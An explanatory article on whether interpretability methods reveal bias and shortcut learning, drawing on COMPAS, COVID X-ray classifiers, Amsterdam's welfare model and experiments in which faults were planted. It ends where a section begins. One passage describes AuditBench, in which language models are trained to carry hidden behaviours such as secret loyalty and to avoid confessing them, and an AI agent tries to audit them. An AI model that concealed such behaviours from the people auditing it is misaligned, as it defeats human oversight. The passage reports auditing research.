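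The usual accuracy test could not have exposed the asthma problem. The asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the model was correct to predict low risk for them. A matched test would have revealed it, because changing "asthma" from yes to no would have raised the predicted risk. But someone would have had to think of testing asthma and know enough medicine to see that the result was dangerous. The curves let a doctor look through all 46 inputs without suspecting any of them beforehand.

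Medical knowledge is necessary in either case, because nothing in the model shows that the asthma term is an error. Caruana points out that the unedited model works well for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. It is unsafe only when someone uses it to decide what care to give.

This kind of reading also gets harder as models grow. A second model in the same 2015 study, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers presented the six largest terms for each of three patients rather than trying to go through them all. They propose sorting terms by importance when there are too many to read, but a term that matters only to a small group of patients could end up far down the list.

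### COMPAS, a score that outsiders had to reconstruct

American courts and jails use COMPAS risk scores to judge, among other things, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Their maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the exact calculation secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. It published its method in 2016 as *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

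ProPublica's journalists found that 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. The journalists could run this outcome test without the formula. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company disclosed only the basics of the formula, such as its use of education levels and employment.

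Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, replied that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown the score to be racially biased. Northpointe argued that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support that, since among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that the score looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified. The two sides were using different standards, and a score generally cannot meet both when the groups' base rates differ.

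*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, on which the main finding depends.

ProPublica also tested whether race itself affected the score. Its regression estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record to get a medium or high score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that this estimate was unreliable because outsiders had misunderstood how COMPAS uses age.

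Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed negative weight. Rudin and her co-authors reasoned that people with no criminal history before their current arrest should have the lowest possible scores for their age. If the guide were right, a plot of the lowest score at each age would be a straight line, but the plots for both the general and the violence score were bent. They estimated that the general score falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

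They then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race as an input. Race made little difference. For the general score, their best model's typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, so even a formula simple enough to memorise can produce a gap in error rates.

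This reconstruction could not rule out that the score contains proxies for race, because Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, which they expected to correlate strongly with race. They acknowledge that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. They also write that ProPublica's journalists assumed a straight-line effect of age, but the published regression sorts defendants into three age bands. These bands are still crude, because the score keeps changing with age within each one, so an age difference between black and white defendants in the same band could look like an effect of race.

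Northpointe's staff replied that the guide was an informal description and that the score counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) objected that the "informal description" was an equation. But the three researchers also repeated their analysis with arrests. The link between the score and criminal history, which had seemed surprisingly weak in their first attempt, was now somewhat clearer. This correction rather supports their argument, because secrecy had misled them too.

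Secrecy also makes individual errors harder to correct. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not have the formula.

In 2020 the company behind COMPAS was trying to make its model public under a patent. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions use COMPAS and that its weights are still proprietary. An outcome test revealed the model's unequal errors in 2016. If the formula were public, people could trace the inputs behind those errors, though they would still disagree about which standard of fairness to apply.

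### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many research teams trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such systems relied on image features unrelated to the disease. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2021 (Allen School, 2021).

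The cause was how developers had collected their data. Images of infected patients often came from different sources than those of uninfected patients. If one source draws arrows on its X-rays and the other doesn't, a network can tell the two groups apart by detecting arrows. It can do so equally well from differences in how patients were standing or how sharp the images are.

DeGrave and his co-authors had full access to the models because they had trained them. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they designed a network representative of those in dozens of studies and audited hundreds of slight variations of it. They first tested the networks on images from new sources, and accuracy fell. They then used post hoc explanations to find out which parts of the images the networks relied on.

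An outcome test therefore revealed the problem, and inspection then identified the cause. This order matters for the claim that interpretability finds bias, because the researchers already suspected shortcuts when they inspected the network. But they warn that testing on outside data is not enough, because a second hospital may mark its X-rays the same way as the first, and a network that relies on the markings would then pass.

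The flawed systems probably did little harm. One of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis*, in Imaging Technology News, quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent".

Some later researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, the dataset contains a shortcut that any classifier could exploit. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality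 Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents free software that checks large image collections before anyone trains a model on them. Developers can use both methods without interpreting a classifier.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In the most thorough recent case, Amsterdam tried hard to avoid bias in Smart Check, a model it developed to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Flagged applicants did not lose benefits automatically, but investigators could demand their bank statements and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and they published their findings in June 2025.

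Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs. None of them was gender, nationality or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could act as proxies. The city gave the reporters code, documentation and several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests and the city ran them. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025), which sets out their methods, includes these results for the first version:

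| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share flagged wrongly, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that investigators considered 60% of the applications from non-Dutch applicants in this data, and 47% of those from Dutch applicants, worth pursuing. Those verdicts may be biased, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. Amsterdam chose the second measure as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

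The city tested this version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

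To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among cases with nothing to find. After retraining, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The first model had also flagged innocent full-time parents more often than other innocent applicants, and the correction widened that difference. Even so, the City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

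From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved it that November.

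The model's threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which partly explains the failure. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms. But Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain why the bias changed direction, even though the model had only 15 inputs and a form designed for people to read. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from the earlier ones, or the investigators may have judged them differently.

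All the evidence of bias in the reporters' account comes from counting errors by group. A person reading the 15 curves could learn how each input changes the score, but not how often the inputs occur in each group of applicants or what an investigator will conclude about those applicants. In this case, the outcome tests revealed the original bias, its apparent removal and its return in another form. Transparency helped outsiders check the city's work, though mostly because the city released its code and ran the outsiders' tests.

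### Other recent inspections

Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* had earlier obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm and its training data. Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the system, tested how it behaved, and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. As in Amsterdam, the finding came from these tests, which access to the model made possible. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

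Van Zetten (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Bias Detection for Machine Learning Applications*, worked inside a large Dutch insurer that used machine learning to detect fraud in mortgage applications. He built tools to explain the model's predictions with Shapley values and rules, but to check for bias he used a different tool, Aequitas, which needs only the model's decisions and the true outcomes. He found that women's honest applications triggered a fraud warning 47% more often than men's. The explanations were for staff who reviewed individual cases, so this was not a fair comparison of the two methods.

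*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined a language model trained on American hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from real notes, changed only the patient's race and gender, and compared the probabilities the model gave to particular words. The model was less likely to predict "requested" or "agreed" for Black patients than for white men. Someone who had inspected only the training data would have expected the opposite, because "requesting" appears almost twice as often in the notes about Black patients.

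Soetan reports that 21 of her 32 significant results contradicted the pattern in the notes, and concludes that the model generates most of its bias instead of inheriting it. That conclusion is shaky, because if the directions were random, 21 or more contradictions would occur about 5% of the time. The study also relies on output probabilities, so it is closer to an outcome test than to an inspection of the model's workings.

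### Why case reports cannot give a success rate

Researchers have much more reason to publish an inspection that uncovers something alarming than one that finds nothing, and an inspection that misses a bias produces no report of it. The asthma rule is memorable for this reason, but it doesn't show how many dangerous patterns doctors have overlooked in other readable models. Amsterdam is unusual because the city disclosed a failure. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, so whatever an inspection might have found is missing from the record.

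Some of the published findings may be wrong. Caruana and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death jumps at age 86. They suggest that doctors may treat the very old differently, but also that the jump may be an accident of the data. Both explanations are plausible, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which is right. The suspected cause of the chest pain result is also unconfirmed, though it is easy to accept without further evidence because it closely resembles the explanation for asthma. Only the people who keep the COMPAS formula secret could check the reconstruction of it.

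The X-ray study had a better check, because the networks' accuracy fell on images from new sources. But DeGrave and colleagues chose systems whose training data made shortcuts likely. Their results are strong evidence about those systems but provide little evidence of how often the same explanations would wrongly indicate a fault in a sound system. Measuring that requires models that researchers already know to be faulty or sound.

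## Experiments in which a fault was planted

Researchers can count an inspection method's misses and false alarms if they plant the fault themselves. They alter the training data so that an irrelevant cue predicts the label, train some models on the altered data and others on the original, and test whether the method distinguishes the two groups of models.

Suppose a researcher retypes the record of every defaulted loan in a bank's archive in capital letters. She trains 50 models on the altered archive and 50 on the original, shuffles them and gives them to inspectors. The inspectors flag 40 of the faulty models and 30 of the sound ones, so they catch 80% of the faults but raise false alarms on 60% of the sound models. Case reports would probably describe the 40 faults they caught and omit the 30 false alarms.

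By planting a fault, a researcher can also test separately whether inspectors can find it and whether they can confirm it. The researcher can tell half of the inspectors about the capitals and leave the others to discover them.

Real models have learned cues very similar to planted ones, even though planted cues can look artificial. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

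### Saliency maps, concept tests and influence rankings

Many planting experiments use image classifiers. A common way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which is a feature attribution drawn as a picture. Each pixel of the map shows how much the matching pixel of the image affects the model's score for a class. LIME and Shapley values need only the model's outputs, but most saliency maps also need its gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. If F(x) is the class score for image x, the simplest map is

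M(x) = |∂F(x)/∂x|

The plain gradient can miss pixels that matter. Suppose a score rises one for one with a pixel's brightness from 0 to 0.3 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.9, making the pixel slightly brighter changes nothing, so its gradient is zero, although turning it black would lower the score by 0.3. A method called integrated gradients accounts for such pixels by averaging the gradient along a path from an all-black image to the real one, then multiplying by the change in brightness. Here, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the pixel gets 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3.

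Two other variants are common. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient backwards through the network and discards negative values at each layer.

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the inspector chooses, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The inspector collects images with and without the tag, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights give a direction, a line in the space of activations along which the concept varies. The inspector then calculates whether moving an image's activations along that line would raise the class score:

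S(x) = ∇F(h) · v

Here h is the set of activations that image x produces, and v is the direction. With two activations, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), the result is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more of the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which this result is positive. Any two sets of images will produce a direction, even if it is meaningless, so inspectors repeat the training many times and test whether the TCAV score is statistically reliable.

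Influence ranking sorts the training examples by their effect on one prediction. It estimates how much the model's error on a test image would change if one training example counted slightly more and someone retrained the model. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so researchers use an approximation:

I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

The two gradients measure how the errors on the test image xₜ and the training example xᵢ respond to small changes in the model's parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the total training error around its minimum. If nearly all the examples with the most influence on a tagged X-ray have tags too, the inspector has reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag.

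### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all of these methods in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who has to check a medical model before a hospital uses it, without knowing that the model relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. Been Kim, who led the original work on TCAV, was one of the researchers.

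The researchers trained networks to estimate a child's stage of bone development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task they planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the tag version of the hand data, for example, they pasted "MGH" onto the X-rays of children in the pre-puberty class.

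A network may not learn a cue even when it is available, so the researchers tested whether each model had. They took untagged images that the model had not classified as pre-puberty, added the tag and ran them through the model again. The share that switched to pre-puberty is the model's "spurious score". They counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound only if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

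This check is an outcome test, and anyone who suspects the tag can run it without an explanation. The explanations are therefore most useful to an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag.

Adebayo and his co-authors compared saliency maps with an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three kinds of comparison:

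- To test detection of a known cue, they gave a faulty model an image with the tag. The correct map would highlight the tag and nothing else, so high similarity to that map is good.
- To test detection of an unknown cue, they gave a faulty model and a sound one the same image without the tag. If the maps look alike, nothing in them will alert an engineer who has only ordinary images, so high similarity is bad.
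- To test for false alarms, they gave a sound model an image with the tag. High similarity to the faulty model's map, or to the map that would be correct for a faulty model, is bad because the engineer may reject a model that ignores the tag.

For the known tag, the faulty models' maps had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.88 to the correct map. An engineer who suspected the tag would often have seen it light up. But the maps also highlighted the tag in sound models, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81. The first figure in each pair is for faulty models and the second for sound ones:

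| Map | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A map is useful for telling the models apart only if it highlights the tag much more in faulty models, which rely on it, than in sound ones, which ignore it. On the dog pictures the difference is small, and the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the sound models. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag more than any other method in the faulty models, but also in the sound ones. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps of this type hardly change when the network's upper layers are altered, which may explain why they reveal so little about what the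 network has learned.

The blurred background defeated the maps even when the inspector knew about it. Similarity to the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. On images without the tag, the maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation, but only 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert an engineer to the tag. By their own scale, however, 0.32 means that the maps looked quite different. The difference could be a sign of the fault or ordinary variation between any two networks, and finding out would require comparing sound models with each other. Even if it is a sign of the fault, an engineer looking at an X-ray without a tag has no obvious way to work out that the problem is tags.

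TCAV raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, it revealed the faulty models' reliance on them and did not flag the sound models. It failed on the blur. It also depends on the inspector choosing the right concept. When the researchers tested only medically meaningful concepts, which were six regions of the hand and wrist marked by a radiologist, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly.

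Influence ranking had a similar weakness. If the researchers started from an image with the cue, the most influential training examples for a faulty model tended to contain the cue too, but they had to know to pick such an image. A common quality measure for these rankings is the share of top examples that belong to the same class as the test image. This share was higher for the faulty models. That makes sense because the cue appeared in only one class, but an engineer relying on the measure could wrongly trust a faulty model.

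One possible remedy is ACE, a method that finds concepts itself. It cuts images into segments, groups the similar ones and tests each group with TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step and found that it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Similarity scores are only a stand-in for what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. Each participant saw the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and left the others uninformed. The median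 ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The participants who did not know what was wrong with the faulty model were the most likely to benefit from an explanation, but none of the explanations helped them enough to conclusively reject the model. Among the informed participants, only those using TCAV conclusively rejected it.

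The explanations may still have had some effect. Uninformed people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the faulty model a neutral 3, while those who saw no explanation gave it a 4. People who saw influence rankings gave both models a 3, which suggests that they were cautious in general more than that they detected the fault.

Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field, so the study is weaker evidence about specialists who audit models. Adebayo and colleagues add that they tested only images, and cite a similar experiment on text in which each method's success depended on the task and the cue.

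### A classifier in place of the reader

A few months later, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which argues that some of these explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. They replaced the human reader with a second neural network and measured how often that network, given one explanation, correctly classified the explained model as faulty or not.

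They used two collections of computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models that differed in their random starting points. Explanations from 70 models of each kind trained the reader network, and the other 30 of each kind served as the test. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores were:

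| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | stripe | noise | 3D shapes: square | stripe | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (integrated gradients) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influence ranking | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score was above chance. On the 3D shapes, the reader network could identify a faulty model from its saliency map almost without error, even when the image lacked the cue and came from a class other than the one in which the researchers had planted it. Cardozo and his co-authors saw nothing in those maps that a person might use.

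They also criticise the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In a toy task with hearts and ovals, they compared an ideal saliency map, which always highlighted the right area, with a worthless one made of random noise. The measure for known cues gave the ideal map 1.00 and the noise 0.97. The reader network's accuracy was 0.82 with the ideal map and 0.51 with the noise, which clearly showed that the noise was useless. Accuracy also has the advantage of meaning the same thing for every kind of explanation, while Adebayo and colleagues had to use different statistics for maps, concepts and rankings.

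The method has a basis in information theory. If the reader network makes the best possible use of the explanations, its average error in bits is

loss = 1 − D(faulty, sound)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If faulty and sound models produce exactly the same range of explanations, D is 0 and the reader can only guess. If the two ranges never overlap, D is 1 and the reader need never be wrong. In practice, the networks were rarely good enough for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

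The two papers' results are compatible because the papers measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether maps look different and whether people reject faulty models after seeing explanations. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether explanations contain any information that distinguishes faulty models from sound ones, including patterns too subtle for people to see.

The word "unknown" also has a different meaning in the second paper. Cardozo and colleagues trained the reader network separately for each cue, using thousands of explanations labelled as coming from a faulty or a sound model. An engineer with a single model has no such collection, and she could build one only by planting a cue she had already thought of. The scores do not show whether a network trained to recognise reliance on stripes would notice reliance on a hospital tag. If one could, software might be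 able to warn engineers about cues they had never considered.

### Reading a formula and catching its mistakes

People may struggle with explanations because the models are opaque, and might do better with a formula they could read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

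The participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation varied.

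The fault was in the model's weight for bathrooms, which worked for ordinary apartments but added $700,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms instead of one. In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced ten ordinary apartments and then two with more bathrooms than bedrooms. If transparency helps people catch mistakes, those who could see the weight should have given prices further from the model's inflated price.

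Instead, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not. Their estimates were also less accurate for the two-bathroom apartment, which was real and had a known sale price. People who saw the two-input version of the formula were best at predicting the model's price, but they were no more likely to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

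The second experiment used prices a tenth as high, in case people were unused to New York's, and got nearly the same results with 750 new participants. In the third, people wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before learning there was a model. This time, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes.

That suggested that people who have weights to look at may pay less attention to the apartment and fail to notice that it is odd. In the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants, in red text, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without this message, people who saw the formula did worse, as before, but the difference essentially disappeared when the message was shown.

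These experiments are about pricing errors, not discrimination, and the participants were not trained inspectors. They are most relevant to staff who use a model case by case, such as a loan officer who sees the bank's formula next to each application. The researchers read the model's weights beforehand, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the trick apartments accordingly. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula thus helped the researchers, who studied it in advance, but hindered the participants, who were busy with individual apartments.

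### Data scientists and flawed data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues, including Caruana of the pneumonia study, studied people whose job is to build and check models. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into a well-known set of American census records from 1994, used to predict who earned more than $50,000.

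Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data, a trained model and an interpretability tool. Six had an explainable boosting machine, the type of readable model that Amsterdam used, and five had Shapley values for an opaque model. The researchers asked them about each problem area and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The number who noticed each problem was:

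| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the researchers had replaced the age with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| One employer appeared under three names, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
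| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 of 11 |

The last two problems are matters of general knowledge, and people could raise them without looking at a chart. The first four were faults in the data that might show up in the explanations. On average, only a quarter of the participants noticed each of these, even though the questions directed them to the relevant feature, which made the task closer to confirming a fault than to finding one. To test the age problem, for example, the researchers asked about the relationship between age and income, and the chart had a sharp spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

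Kaur and her co-authors followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Half saw the real explanations, and half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to express suspicion about the data or the model, and they rated it about as ready for use as the other group did. Across the survey, roughly two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

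One reason is that few people understood the charts. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and only 1.9% could do so for charts of the whole model. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

People using the explainable boosting machine's charts read them more accurately, and with less effort, than people using Shapley charts. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This supports the case for transparent models over post hoc explanations, but it does not show that people with transparent models found more faults.

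Both groups received explanations from researchers studying their reactions. A company may have other motives, and Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing, warn that explanations can be made to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added a control group working without an interpretability tool, which the 2020 study lacked. They gave 119 practitioners the same census data with two faults, the false ages and the duplicated education column, and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The control group had to write or find its own code to analyse the model. The other participants had charts from an explainable boosting machine, charts of Shapley values, or one of two interactive tools.

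The control group answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% to 44% in the groups with tools. It also spent about 20 minutes on them, compared with three to five minutes in the other groups. The researchers think people with charts settle for the first answer that seems good enough. They had hoped interactive tools would encourage more thought, but these took more effort and did not improve accuracy.

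The experiment may exaggerate the harm. Every question included a wrong answer that looked right after a quick look at the charts, which would mostly have misled people who had charts. The accuracy figure also measures how well people answered questions about the model, not whether they noticed the planted faults. But people who answered more accurately also tended to suspect errors in the data and to have less confidence in their own answers. The time difference is also hard to dismiss, since an inspector who stops after four minutes is unlikely to find a subtle bias with any tool.

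### Subtler faults and automated inspectors

The hospital tag is easy to find because it sits in one small area. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that cues linked to demographic bias can be spread across an image, with no consistent location. A saliency map that finds the tag may therefore be poor at finding signs of a patient's sex or ethnicity, just as the maps in 2022 were poor at finding the blur.

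Newer benchmarks include cues of this kind. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) pastes pictures of clothing onto photographs and plants one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. The paper uses the benchmark to study training methods that steer a model's explanations towards the object it is supposed to recognise.

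*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies how common the cue is in another way, by adding a patch to different shares of the dog pictures in a training set. The researchers then put the same patch on pictures of ships. A model that has learned the cue should mistake these ships for dogs, and do so more often if more of the training dogs had patches. The researchers use these mistakes to test a method that combines influence ranking with saliency maps to identify an influential training picture and the part of it that mattered. Because the method starts from a wrong prediction, an engineer could try it without first guessing the cue, if her test data contained such mistakes.

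Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the parts of each recording that explain a classifier's decision and have AI models describe them. A language model then lists the descriptions that recur, and a person checks the list for anything that should be irrelevant. The researchers tested the method on collections of sounds with and without a spurious correlation. Unlike with TCAV, nobody has to name the concept in advance, and the reviewer reads one list instead of hundreds of separate explanations.

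For large language models, researchers plant behaviours instead of visual cues. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then measure how much each tool helps an investigator discover it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, covering 14 kinds of behaviour, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal the planted behaviour. The investigator is an autonomous AI agent.

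Interpretability tools that look inside the model sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that need only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. An AI system that can easily generate thousands of tests makes outcome tests better at finding faults that nobody suspects, which removes part of the advantage of inspection.

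The result may not apply to biases that a model picks up by accident. In *AuditBench*, the agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The behaviour was easier to discover in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and harder still in models better trained not to confess it. *Would this change your answer* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours helps as much with natural ones.

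## Finding and removing a gender shortcut in a text classifier

Most of the experiments with planted faults tested only whether people noticed the fault. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024, revised 2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues also tried to remove one. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Then they searched the network for the parts that responded to gender and switched them off, a method they call SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming).

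The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 covering 28 professions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that gender is not a separate input, but a model can infer it from names, pronouns and other expressions. Marks and his co-authors trained their classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. A classifier could label those biographies correctly by learning either that "she" means nurse or that "hospital" means nurse. To tell the two apart, the researchers kept a test set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

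### The indirect effect of one component

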